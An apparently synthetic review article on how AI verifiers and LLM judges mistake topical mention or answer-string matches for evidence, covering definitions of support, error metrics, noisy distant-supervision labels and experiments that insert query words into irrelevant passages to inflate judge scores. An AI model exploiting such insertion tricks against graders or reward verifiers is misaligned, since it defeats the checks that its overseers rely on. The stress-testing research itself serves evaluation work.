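# Topical mention and evidential support in AI verifiers

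## What it means for a text to support a claim

An AI verifier is a model or program that takes a claim and a text and decides whether the text supports the claim. Some verifiers are classifiers trained only for this task. Many are LLM judges, which are general large language models prompted to act as graders. Without a verifier, people have to check claims by hand, which is slow and costs money. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a price of about a dollar per human judgment.

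A verifier may accept a text because it discusses the subject of the claim (a topical mention) or contains the exact words of the answer (answer containment), even though nothing in the text gives a reason to believe the claim. This mistake has its own line of research. Identifying it requires an account of what support is, and researchers use more than one.

### What a verifier receives and returns

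In AI search, the verifier checks attribution, the link between a generated statement and its cited source. Yue and colleagues give their verifier the user's question, the answer and the cited reference. It returns "attributable" if the reference fully supports the answer, "contradictory" if the two conflict, and "extrapolatory" if the reference has too little information to decide. In their extrapolatory example, a search engine was asked for the highest price of a gallon of regular gas in the US in 2022. It answered $6.34, in California, and cited a news story. The story is about US gas prices and gives a national average of $4.865, but the extract provided does not include the California figure.

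A fact-checking system starts with only a claim and has to find its own sources. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) analysed one such system, which runs on an open-weights model with 9 billion parameters. Its final component, the judge, receives the claim and at most eight passages. It returns a verdict (supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence), a stance and a confidence for each passage, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification. These outputs don't always agree. One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The judge received the right sentence, wrote that it refuted the claim, and marked the passage as refuting, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. A rule in the surrounding program detected the mismatch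 and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Graders check writing that already has citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) studies a legal verifier that gets the text of a cited page and a paragraph with the citation to that page marked, and answers YES or NO with a rationale. The clinical judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gets a question, one sentence from an answer to it, and the guideline quotation that the sentence cites.

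In training, the verifier's verdict goes to an algorithm, and usually no person reads it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of responses to one prompt, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0 as the reward signal, and the algorithm makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Much of this work concerns verifiers that compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against tests, so a judge that reads a passage is only one of several kinds.

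### One claim and five passages

In an invented example, someone asks when a bridge opened and receives this claim as the answer: "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931 and was the first bridge in its county to carry trams." A search might return these five passages.

| Passage | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|
| *Salmon:* "Salmon return to the northern rivers each autumn, and anglers follow them." | Off topic |
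| *Photographers:* "The Orrin Bridge is a favourite with photographers, who come for the view of the old mill at dusk." | On topic only |
| *Paint:* "The last repainting of the Orrin Bridge took 1931 litres of green paint." | Contains the answer string, gives no evidence |
| *Ribbon:* "The mayor cut the ribbon on the Orrin Bridge on 4 May 1931, and cars crossed it the same afternoon." | Supports part of the claim |
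| *Trams:* "When the Orrin Bridge opened in 1931, trams ran across it from the first morning. No bridge in the county had carried them before." | Supports the whole claim |

A program that counted shared words would rank the paint passage well above the salmon passage, since it contains the bridge's name and the number 1931. But the paint passage supports the claim about as little as the salmon passage does, because it would read the same if the bridge had opened in 1890.

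### Entailment and its three labels

The oldest formal treatment of this relation in language technology is textual entailment. Under the standard definition, repeated in the guidelines for the Text Analysis Conference's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Readers may draw on background knowledge, but that knowledge must not entail the hypothesis by itself. A text therefore does not support a commonly known fact merely by appearing next to it.

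*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples to the standard definition of entailment, which is based on what a reader would infer. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something, but the sentence doesn't entail that. Under the paper's revised definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader *would be justified* in inferring it from what the text expresses. The change matters for topical mention because if most readers skimmed the photographers passage and concluded that the claim was true, the standard definition would arguably count this as entailment. The revised definition wouldn't, because the inference is unjustified however many people make it.

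Datasets usually represent the relation with three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption (entailed), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one (contradicted). Like the original, the neutral caption describes running dogs. Neutral sentences in this collection are mostly on topic because the workers wrote them about the same scene.

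The photographers passage is neutral in just this way. Suppose that every word of it is true. The bridge might have opened in 1931 or in some other year, and the first tram in the county might have crossed it or another bridge. The paint passage is neutral for the same reason. So is the ribbon passage, if the label has to cover the whole claim: it settles the year and leaves the trams open. Change its date to 1934 and it becomes a contradiction, since one bridge can't have opened in both years. (Even contradiction rests on an assumption about reference. A report of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a report of one that sank in the Atlantic conflict only if they describe the same sinking, as Bowman and colleagues point out. A named bridge makes this easier.)

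A three-label scheme thus gives the salmon, the photographers, the paint and the ribbon the same label. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier schemes that used yes or no, schemes that separated full, partial and no support, and the three attribution labels of Yue and colleagues. It merges them all into "attributable" and "not attributable" so that results from seven datasets are comparable. The drawback is that a text that proves half of a claim gets the same label as a text about salmon.

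### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define a standard that annotators can use without training in logic, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

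The annotators first see the statement and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they can tell what the statement means. "He was 25 years old", for example, is unclear unless they know who "he" is and when he was that age. If the statement is clear, they then see the source and decide whether it fully supports *all* of the information in the statement. Misleading wording or a slightly altered detail is enough to fail, so a statement can fail even if its words appear in the source. Because inference is allowed, a source can also support a statement without containing its words. A paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, though it never states his age.

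Only the trams passage passes the test. The paint passage fails because nobody would accept the sentence "According to the note about the paint, the bridge opened in 1931". The ribbon passage also fails, since it gives no evidence about which bridge had trams first.

AIS does not test whether a claim is true. If the trams passage gives the wrong year, the claim is still attributable to the passage, and Rashkin and colleagues expect a separate check on the quality of sources. AIS also measures citation correctness (whether the cited source supports the statement), not citation faithfulness (whether the model actually drew the statement from that source).

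### Establishing a claim or only making it likelier

AIS is strict because it requires the source, taken as true, to establish the whole claim. The judge prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* is also strict, and it is more explicit about how a claim can fall short. Only the quotation counts as evidence. The judge may use the question to identify which patient the claim is about, but not to support the claim. When the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit. The prompt also distinguishes claims that overstate a point in the quotation from claims that add a point missing from it. The Orrin Bridge claim adds the trams, which are missing from the ribbon passage. If the passage had called the bridge "one of the first" in the county to carry trams, the claim would overstate that point.

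In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) start from a much weaker definition of support. They had GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version) check claims from about 1,500 Wikipedia biographies against the articles themselves and against cited web sources. In their annotation prompt, a set of sentences supports a claim if, supposing the sentences were true, they would give you "greater reason to believe" it, all else equal. The model then scored the evidence from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported), with 1 reserved for claims that "would have to be fully true" given the sentences. The prompt therefore contains both standards, and the choice between them depends on the cutoff score. Walden and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported only if it scored 0 or below.

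Philosophers who study evidence know this distinction well. A text *t* can make a claim *c* highly probable, or it can merely raise the probability of *c* from wherever it was before:

- strict: P(*c* | *t*) is close to 1;
- probabilistic: P(*c* | *t*) > P(*c*).

The first line is slightly looser than strict support, which requires the text itself to provide evidence for the claim. A claim that was already nearly certain would satisfy the first line when paired with any text.

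The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about the ribbon passage. Suppose that before reading anything, you think there is a 5% chance that the bridge opened in 1931 and, if it did, a 20% chance that it was the first with trams. The whole claim then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The passage makes the year certain but doesn't change the 20% chance for the trams, so the probability of the claim rises to 20%. This twentyfold increase counts as support on the probabilistic standard, but not on the strict standard, because the claim is still four times as likely to be false as true.

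Under the weaker standard, a passage that only mentions a claim's topic can count as support. For a reader who had never heard of the Orrin Bridge, even the photographers passage makes it slightly more likely that the bridge opened in 1931, because it shows that the bridge exists. A worked example in the prompt of Walden and colleagues is similar. The claim is that exile forces opposed Idi Amin's regime in Uganda. The selected sentences describe a later leader, who took his guerrillas to Kampala in 1986, and they name Amin only as one of the presidents under whom the country had collapsed. The prompt gives this a score of 0.1, so with the line at zero the claim would not count as unsupported. The choice of line may have affected fewer claims than this example suggests, since most scores were near 0 or near 1. Even so, 26.5% of claims in the body of the articles were classed as unsupported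 by their cited sources, and a stricter line could only have raised that figure.

There is a case for the probabilistic standard. Outside mathematics almost no evidence is conclusive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject holds that evidential support calls for "more nuanced tools than plain logical entailment". A receipt showing that the county paid for the bridge in 1929, for example, is evidence a historian should keep. But a person who sees a link after a sentence in an AI-written answer usually expects the source to bear the sentence out, and the receipt doesn't do that.

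Strict rules about support can lower accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues built rules into their fact-checker that overturn a verdict of "supported" unless the judge also reports a supporting passage and full coverage of the claim. On AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, their validation rules as a whole lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%, in the simplest version of the system. But strict counting can also reveal improvements that are missed by a looser measure. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested a system that answers questions about residential leases, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and gave no credit for partial support. As they added safeguards, the share of correct answers rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, while the share of important claims that the cited material fully supported rose from 70.2% to 92.0%.

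### Counting the errors

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. In a false acceptance it passes a text that does not support the claim, and in a false rejection it fails a text that does. Suppose that careful people have judged 100 pairs of claim and text, and that a verifier then judges the same pairs:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text supports the claim | 36 | 4 | 40 |
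| Text does not support the claim | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%, and the false rejection rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. Both rates depend on the standard that the people used. If 10 of the 18 wrongly accepted texts were like the ribbon passage, switching to the probabilistic standard would move them to the top row and lower the false acceptance rate to 8 out of 50, or 16%, without any change to the verifier.

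Papers often report a single score instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (36 of the 54 texts the verifier accepted were correct acceptances) and recall (it accepted 36 of the 40 texts it should have accepted), which here is 0.77. F1 for rejections is 0.79, and macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.78. F1 for acceptances alone penalizes false acceptances only lightly. A program that accepted all 100 texts would have a false acceptance rate of 100% and still score 0.57.

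Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. The verifier and the people agree on 36 + 42 = 78 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.78. If each had given the same number of each verdict at random, they would have agreed on 0.54 × 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.492 of the pairs. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible, which is (0.78 − 0.492) / (1 − 0.492), or about 0.57, for the verifier and 0 for the program that accepts everything.

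People don't agree perfectly either. Using Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two judges, Bowman and colleagues found agreement of 0.77 on contradiction, 0.72 on entailment and only 0.60 on neutral, the label that on-topic passages without evidence should get. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all items have the same label. In Verma's study, three legal analysts agreed unanimously on 80% of a small set of citations from legal briefs, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.07, nominally worse than chance. Ten citations are enough to produce that number if eight get the same unanimous verdict and the other two get one dissenting vote each.

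The term "false positive" needs the most care because papers use it for opposite errors. For Li and colleagues, a positive is a supported claim, so a false positive is a false acceptance. For Verma, a positive is a flagged citation, so a false positive is a valid citation wrongly flagged, which is a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi use the term for a reward given to an incorrect response. "Incorrect" usually refers to the final answer, so a right answer backed by a useless passage would often not count as an error.

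The denominators differ as well. Li and colleagues report 32.8 false positives and 8.0 false negatives for GPT-4, without step-by-step reasoning, on a set of questions from domain experts. These must be percentages of all items, because no other reading yields the macro-F1 of 56.5 in the same row. Half of the items were unsupported, so GPT-4 accepted 32.8 of every 50 unsupported items, a false acceptance rate of about 66%. Verma reports a false positive rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 on court opinions, but a false positive there is a good citation that the model rejected, not an unsupported claim that it accepted. The drop from 32.8 to 4.1 is therefore not evidence of improvement between 2024 and 2026. The false acceptance rate in Verma's study is 100% minus the percentage of corrupted citations that the model caught.

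## Training data that treats an answer string as evidence

Many datasets label a passage as supporting an answer whenever it contains the answer's words, because a program can apply that rule to far more passages than people can read. Under this rule, the note about 1931 litres of green paint counts as evidence that the Orrin Bridge opened in 1931. Several groups have read samples of the passages such rules accept and counted the wrong labels.

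In distant supervision, a program takes recorded facts, such as question-answer pairs or database entries, and searches a large collection of text for passages that contain the words of a fact. It then labels those passages as if someone had read them and found the fact stated there.

### How DrQA labelled its paragraphs

Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built DrQA, which searches Wikipedia for articles and then runs a "reader", a small neural network that marks the answer in a paragraph. To train the reader they needed questions, answers and the paragraphs where the answers could be found. One dataset, SQuAD, had 87,599 such examples, because its annotators wrote each question while looking at a paragraph. Three others had only questions and answers. Chen and colleagues found paragraphs for them in five steps:

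1. Run the search component on the question and take the top five articles.
2. Discard every paragraph that lacks an exact match of the known answer.
3. Discard paragraphs under 25 or over 1,500 characters, and any that lack the names mentioned in the question.
4. In each remaining paragraph, count the words and word pairs that the question shares with a 20-word window at the answer.
5. Keep up to five paragraphs with the highest counts. If none shares anything with the question, drop the question.

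Step 2 checks for answer containment, and most of the other steps check for topical mention. No step checks whether the passage supports the answer. Suppose the question is "When did the Orrin Bridge open?" and the recorded answer is "1931". The photographers passage fails at step 2 because it has no date. The paint passage contains "1931" and shares the words "the Orrin Bridge" with the question. The ribbon passage, which does answer the question, shares exactly the same words. Both would enter the training set with the same label.

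Chen and colleagues still got better results when they added the labels to the SQuAD data. The share of exactly correct answers on the three datasets rose from 19.7% to 25.4%, from 11.8% to 20.7% and from 24.5% to 36.5%. They attribute most of the gain to having more data of the same kind as the test questions. They don't estimate how many of the labels were wrong.

### How often the string comes without evidence

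In *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021) examined 20 training questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They chose questions for which at least one of the top three retrieved passages contained the answer. In 30% of the cases, the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for the answer.

One of their examples asks who is in charge of enforcing the Pendleton Act of 1883, a law on hiring by merit in the US government. The recorded answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. The retrieved passage containing this name says that the Act's author later became the Commission's first chairman, but it doesn't mention enforcement. Another question asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the recorded answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The matching passage mentions that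 Mendeleev's work had been published, then says that John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups in 1864. A careful reader with only this passage would probably answer "Newlands".

Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of the rate. If 30% means six questions out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to about 52%. The sample is more useful for ruling out a very low rate, because if only 10% of such cases lacked evidence, a random sample of 20 would contain six or more of them about 1% of the time. The result also applies only to top-ranked passages for one dataset, and it depends on how strictly the reader defines support. A third example asks who plays Skyler in a television series, and the passages list the right actress among the cast without giving her role. This counts as support on the probabilistic standard, since it narrows the answer to five names, but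 not on the strict standard.

(The 30% is a share of the passages or cases that the rule accepted. In the table of 100 pairs in the previous section, it corresponds to 18 out of 54, not to the false acceptance rate of 18 out of 60. To compute a false acceptance rate, one would also need to know how many unsupportive passages the rule rejected.)

A passage can also contain both a good match and several useless ones. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Which composer did pianist Clara Wieck marry in 1840?" The document mentions Robert Schumann six times. One mention concerns an episode of *Seinfeld*, and another a letter of introduction that Brahms received. Only the fourth, which calls Schumann the husband of Clara, is relevant to the question. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with documents,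 the answer matches an average of 2.7 places per question. Min and colleagues assume that only one match is right, which would make about 63% of the matches spurious, though the document as a whole may still support the answer.

The same problem occurs with numerical answers. One question in their paper asks how many yards longer one kicker's best field goal was than another's, and the answer is 4. The correct calculation is 40 − 36, but the match report also contains the numbers for 41 − 37 and 10 − 6, so a program that looks for any calculation equal to 4 accepts all three.

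### Two names in one sentence

Chen and colleagues borrowed distant supervision from relation extraction, the task of turning sentences into database entries such as "Mozart, lived in, Vienna". Its rule is that if a database links two entities by some relation, any sentence that mentions both "must be evidence for that relation" (Christodoulopoulos and Mittal, 2018, *Simple Large-scale Relation Extraction from Unstructured Text*).

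Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), in *False Positive and Cross-relation Signals in Distant Supervision Data*, paid 15 crowd workers to read each of 2,500 sentences and mark which of 16 relations it expressed. They compared the majority view with the automatic labels on half of the sentences. The share of wrong labels varied widely between relations, and for "origin" and "place of death" it was above 90%. People often die where they live, so the database used for labelling tends to list the same city as a person's residence and place of death. One sentence describes Mozart and Salieri as composers who lived in Vienna, and the labelling program marked it as evidence that Mozart died there. Mozart did die in Vienna, so checking the label against the facts would not have revealed the error. Only about 7% of the workers thought the sentence expressed where he died, while about 87% thought it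 expressed where he lived.

Some false labels have other causes. Christodoulopoulos and Mittal checked 1,000 examples by hand and found that 67% were false positives, many of which came from matching the wrong entity. In a sentence about the end of a war, for instance, the program matched "end" to the database's entry for cause of death. When they restricted the matching to names that the database connects with the subject of the article, false positives fell to 1%, but false negatives rose from 3% to 39%. The 67% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a sentence names the right pair but omits the relation.

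### String matching as a measure of evidence

Answer containment also serves as a metric. Chen and colleagues report that their search component succeeded on 77.8% of SQuAD questions, counting a success whenever the answer text appeared anywhere in the top five articles. Asai and colleagues use the same measure for Natural Questions and report 82.1% for the top 20 passages, despite their own finding about such passages. These figures are reasonable upper limits on how often a reader could copy the answer from the passages, but they overstate the share of questions with evidence by an unknown amount.

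Containment can also miss useful documents. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests several ways of scoring a document's usefulness to a search agent, including containment as "the crudest version of the assumption" that a document can be scored in isolation. Removing a document that doesn't contain the answer can still hurt an agent that searches in several steps.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurement of both errors. It studied long documents with charts and tables, where the same fact often appears in several places. It tested whether matching the numbers and quoted phrases in each fact could find those places, using a human review of a few dozen questions for comparison. Precision was 0.21 and recall 0.68, so about four in five matches did not establish the fact, and the method missed about a third of the places that did. On the related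 task of finding whole pages that repeat a fact, string matching had a recall of 0.88 but a precision of only 0.25, because numbers such as "41%" recur with unrelated meanings. For 46% of the questions in one benchmark, the answer string appeared on none of the pages with the evidence. These rates are worse than the 30% reported by Asai and colleagues, probably in part because a percentage is much easier to match by accident than the name of a government commission.

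*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026), which measures whether another web search is worthwhile for an agent, uses containment more cautiously. A DeepSeek model grades most answers by meaning, and containment is a secondary check. It examines the agent's answer, not a source, and marks it correct if it includes the reference answer as an unbroken run of words. This is looser than the exact-match rule, which also serves as a reward signal for search agents. The two methods give similar estimates of the benefit of searching, 5.7 percentage points by meaning and 4.9 by containment. In an audited sample, 15 answers passed the containment check but failed exact match. Two AI panels each confirmed ten of them and left five unresolved, so there is no proven false acceptance in this small set.

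The sources behind the reference answers did worse in a separate audit of 400 questions. The supplied paragraphs supported the reference answer in 270 cases, contained too little information in 106 and contradicted it in 18, while the other six cases were ambiguous. An agent's answer can match the reference in all of these cases, so a match doesn't show whether the paragraphs support the answer.

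A related bias affects research on training data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier benchmarks for tracing facts were "heavily biased towards detecting lexical overlap". The examples marked as correct shared so many words with the query that BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words, often beat methods that examine the model itself. To reduce this overlap, *DATE-LM* replaced names in the supporting examples with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's top 50 results then included 31% of the relevant examples, compared with 63% for the best method. Some overlap remained, since BM25 still tended to rank at least one relevant example near the top.

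### Whether the noise makes judges lenient

The studies above show that string-match labels are often wrong, but they don't establish that these labels have taught today's LLM judges to accept too much. One could test this directly by training one verifier on string-match labels and an identical one on human judgments of support, then comparing how often each wrongly accepts passages that contain the answer but no evidence for it. None of the studies did this, though some measured how spurious labels affect models that answer questions or extract relations.

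The damage depends on how the training uses the matches. Min and colleagues trained a reader built on BERT, a language model from 2018, in two main ways. If *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the places where the answer matches, and P(*z*) is the probability the model gives to each, the quantities to minimise are:

- all matches: −log(P(*z*₁) + … + P(*z*ₙ));
- likeliest match only: −log(the largest P(*z*)).

A model that gives each of the six Schumann mentions a probability of one sixth gets a perfect score of 0 on the first measure, even though it can't tell which mention answers the question. On the second measure it scores log 6, or about 1.8, and can improve only by giving one mention a higher probability than the others. The second method did better on all the datasets tested, and raised accuracy on the arithmetic questions from 39.7% to 52.8%.

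They then deliberately added noise by loosening the matching rule on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, so that the average question had 7.1 candidate matches instead of 4.3. The score of the model trained on all matches fell from 56.07 to 51.14, while the other model's fell only from 58.77 to 57.97. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (2021) reports a similar loss, from 72.35 to 67.93, when a question-answering model learned equally from correct and spurious solutions.

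Asai and colleagues came closest to the direct test. They trained a model based on T5-base, a small language model, to answer questions and to predict which passages contain evidence. For the second task, they tried string-match labels and labels from a classifier they had trained to recognise evidence. In a hand check of passages containing the answer, about 95% of the classifier's labels were right. Yet the model answered 47.9% of development questions correctly with the classifier's labels and 47.3% with the string-match labels, a difference of about 50 questions in 8,757. Without the second task, it answered 46.9% correctly. Even the string-match labels seem to have helped slightly, although differences this small could be partly chance. The comparison measured answer accuracy, and a model can answer correctly while accepting useless passages.

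In relation extraction, Dumitrache and colleagues reduced the weight of the "place of death" labels in their training data to reflect the error rate, and overall F1 rose only from 0.20 to 0.21. They had few such labels to correct. Adding labels that the database had missed, and merging relations that workers treated as the same, raised F1 to 0.37.

These models are very different from an LLM judge. The readers were small and learned one task from one kind of label, whereas a general model learns from a vast mixture of text whose contents its developer seldom publishes. String-match labels may be a tiny part of that mixture, and a model can make the same mistake without them. When Chen and colleagues gave their reader the right Wikipedia article instead of the right paragraph, its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 69.5% to 49.4%, and they blamed "highly topical sentences" for many of the errors.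 These figures appear to come from the version trained only on SQuAD, where every question comes with a paragraph that contains its answer. The lack of training paragraphs without an answer may explain the errors better than wrong labels do.

There is also some evidence that current judges do more than match strings. Yuan and colleagues asked two open models that read both text and images whether a quotation by itself established a fact. Precision was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.65 for InternVL3-8B, compared with 0.21 for string matching on the same task. That still means 22% of the quotations Qwen accepted, and 35% of those InternVL accepted, did not establish the fact.

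## Experiments that add matching words without adding evidence

A researcher can test whether matching words affect a model's verdict by adding them to a text without changing the evidence. If the verdict changes, the added words are the likely cause. The earliest such experiments used small models trained for a single task, and later ones used LLM judges.

### Two older tests

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to paragraphs from SQuAD, the question-answering dataset that DrQA's reader trained on. A program wrote these sentences to resemble the question without changing the right answer. For "When did the Orrin Bridge open?", it might add "The Calder Tunnel closed in 1958". The average F1 of sixteen published models, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, fell from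 75% to 36%. When the added words no longer had to be grammatical, the average for four of the models fell to 7%.

Jia and Liang also retrained one model on paragraphs with distractors. According to *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), the retrained model did well on distractors of the same kind. But its score dropped by more than 30% when the distractors used different false answers and came at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. It had probably learned to recognise the added sentences, which is easier than learning to check whether a sentence answers the question.

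McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested entailment models for a similar shortcut, the word-overlap heuristic. A model using this heuristic predicts that one sentence entails another because the first contains every word of the second. For example, "The mayor thanked the engineer" contains every word of "The engineer thanked the mayor" but doesn't entail it. McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, from new pairs with this kind of overlap. Models trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, then among the best language models.

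### Query words in irrelevant passages

Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, ran insertion tests on LLM judges that label relevance, meaning how well a passage answers a search query. Researchers use these labels to compare search systems. The study began with 4,222 unaltered passages that seven search systems had retrieved for 129 queries. Human judges at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already scored them from 0 to 3:

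- 3: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer;
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material;
- 1: it seems related to the query but doesn't answer it;
- 0: it has nothing to do with the query.

Scores of 2 and 3 count as relevant, so a passage that only mentions the topic should get a 1 and fail.

The nine judges were Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, Command-R and Command-R+, Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all released in 2023 or 2024. Most of the larger models agreed with the NIST judges about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies. But they were usually more lenient than the NIST judges, who found 33% of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt that only explained the scale, GPT-4o accepted 32%, GPT-4 53%, Claude 3 Opus 61% and Command-R+ 84%.

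Many of the wrongly accepted passages contained the words of the query. For the query "business architect role definition", GPT-4 accepted a passage that doesn't define the role. The passage reads like a list of headings from a careers website, with a question about what a business architect does, the phrase "Business Architect Role Definition", and then questions about career paths and certifications.

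Alaofi and colleagues then counted query words in all the passages. The passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. The gap was smallest for Claude 3 Haiku, at 75% and 70%. The journal version of the study, *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (2026), reports that the difference was statistically significant for all nine models. For every model, the wrongly accepted passages contained slightly more query words than the correctly accepted ones.

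These differences don't prove that the words caused the errors, because an irrelevant passage that shares many words with a query is usually closer to its topic and may be harder to judge for that reason. Alaofi and colleagues therefore inserted queries into strings of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, and into real passages that both NIST and the model under test had judged irrelevant. They inserted either the whole query or its separate words, at random positions. For example, they put the query "where does the welsh language originate from" between two sentences of a real passage about the surname Welsh. The correct score was still 0 in every case.

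With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26% of the random strings that contained the whole query, which is clearly wrong because the strings are gibberish. The scores for real passages are harder to interpret. GPT-4 raised 32% of them above 0 when the whole query was inserted and 46% when its words were inserted separately, but mostly only to 1. A 1 still counts as a rejection, and it is defensible because a passage about the name Welsh that contains a question about the Welsh language does seem related to the question without answering it.

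Scores varied widely between models. Averaged over three prompts, the mean score for a real irrelevant passage with the whole query inserted was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.38 for GPT-4, 0.53 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.39 for Command-R. For random strings, the mean was 0.00 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Command-R. The comparison on real passages is imperfect because each model was tested only on passages it had already rejected. A very lenient model rejects few passages, and these may be the most obviously irrelevant ones.

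More recent open models show the effect too. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that inserting the English query raised the rate of overestimated relevance from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B.

The errors may matter less when researchers only want to know which of two search systems is better. In the journal version, Alaofi and colleagues ranked 163 sets of search results using LLM labels and compared the rankings with those based on human labels. The LLM labels may have favoured traditional word-matching systems over neural ones, but they found no pair of systems for which a capable LLM and the human judges reached opposite, statistically significant conclusions. A verifier has less room for error because each verdict concerns a particular claim, so its errors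 can't average out.

### An answer, a list of words and a question

An inserted query does more than add words. It is also a question, and a model might take it for a heading with the answer below. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated these effects by adding one of three sentences to the start of an irrelevant passage. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

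- an answer that avoids the query's words: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan", under suitable conditions;
- the query's words without an answer: a statement that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping in text data;
- the query itself.

A judge that scored passages on evidence would raise its score only when the answer was added. Yu and colleagues tested four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. When they added the answer, most of the models gave scores of 1 or 2. Adding the list of words also raised scores, and Gemma rated some of these passages about as highly as those with a real answer, though Qwen's scores mostly stayed at 0. When they added the query, Gemma gave a 3 to most of the irrelevant passages, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected.

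Yu and colleagues also conclude that the models undervalue answers phrased in other words, because the models rarely gave the first kind of passage a 3. This conclusion is less convincing, since an answer surrounded by unrelated material deserves a 2 on the NIST scale, and only scores below 2 are clearly too low. The goldfish example also requires the model to know that goldfish are cyprinids, members of the carp family, so a low score could reflect a gap in vocabulary as well as a reliance on matching words.

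The same models were lenient with unaltered passages. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on passages from two earlier NIST test sets, they rated 19% to 45% too high and 2% to 11% too low. On the four-point scale, 45% to 67% of the scores were too high. These percentages are of all passages, so the false acceptance rates must be higher than the yes-or-no figures.

The models' confidence was little help in finding their errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the label it chose. On the 2019 test set, Gemma averaged 0.989 for false acceptances and 0.987 for correct ones, while Qwen averaged 0.976 and 0.977. Llama had the largest gap, with averages of 0.870 and 0.908 on the 2020 set. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a person for review would miss most of these errors.

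The models did better at comparing passages, but they were often inconsistent. Yu and colleagues showed them pairs of passages in both orders and had them choose the better one. In 24% to 45% of pairs, the choice changed with the order. In the remaining pairs, the models chose the better passage 85% to 93% of the time. Excluding the inconsistent pairs probably removes many of the difficult ones, so these percentages overstate how well the models compare passages.

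### Judges that reject too much

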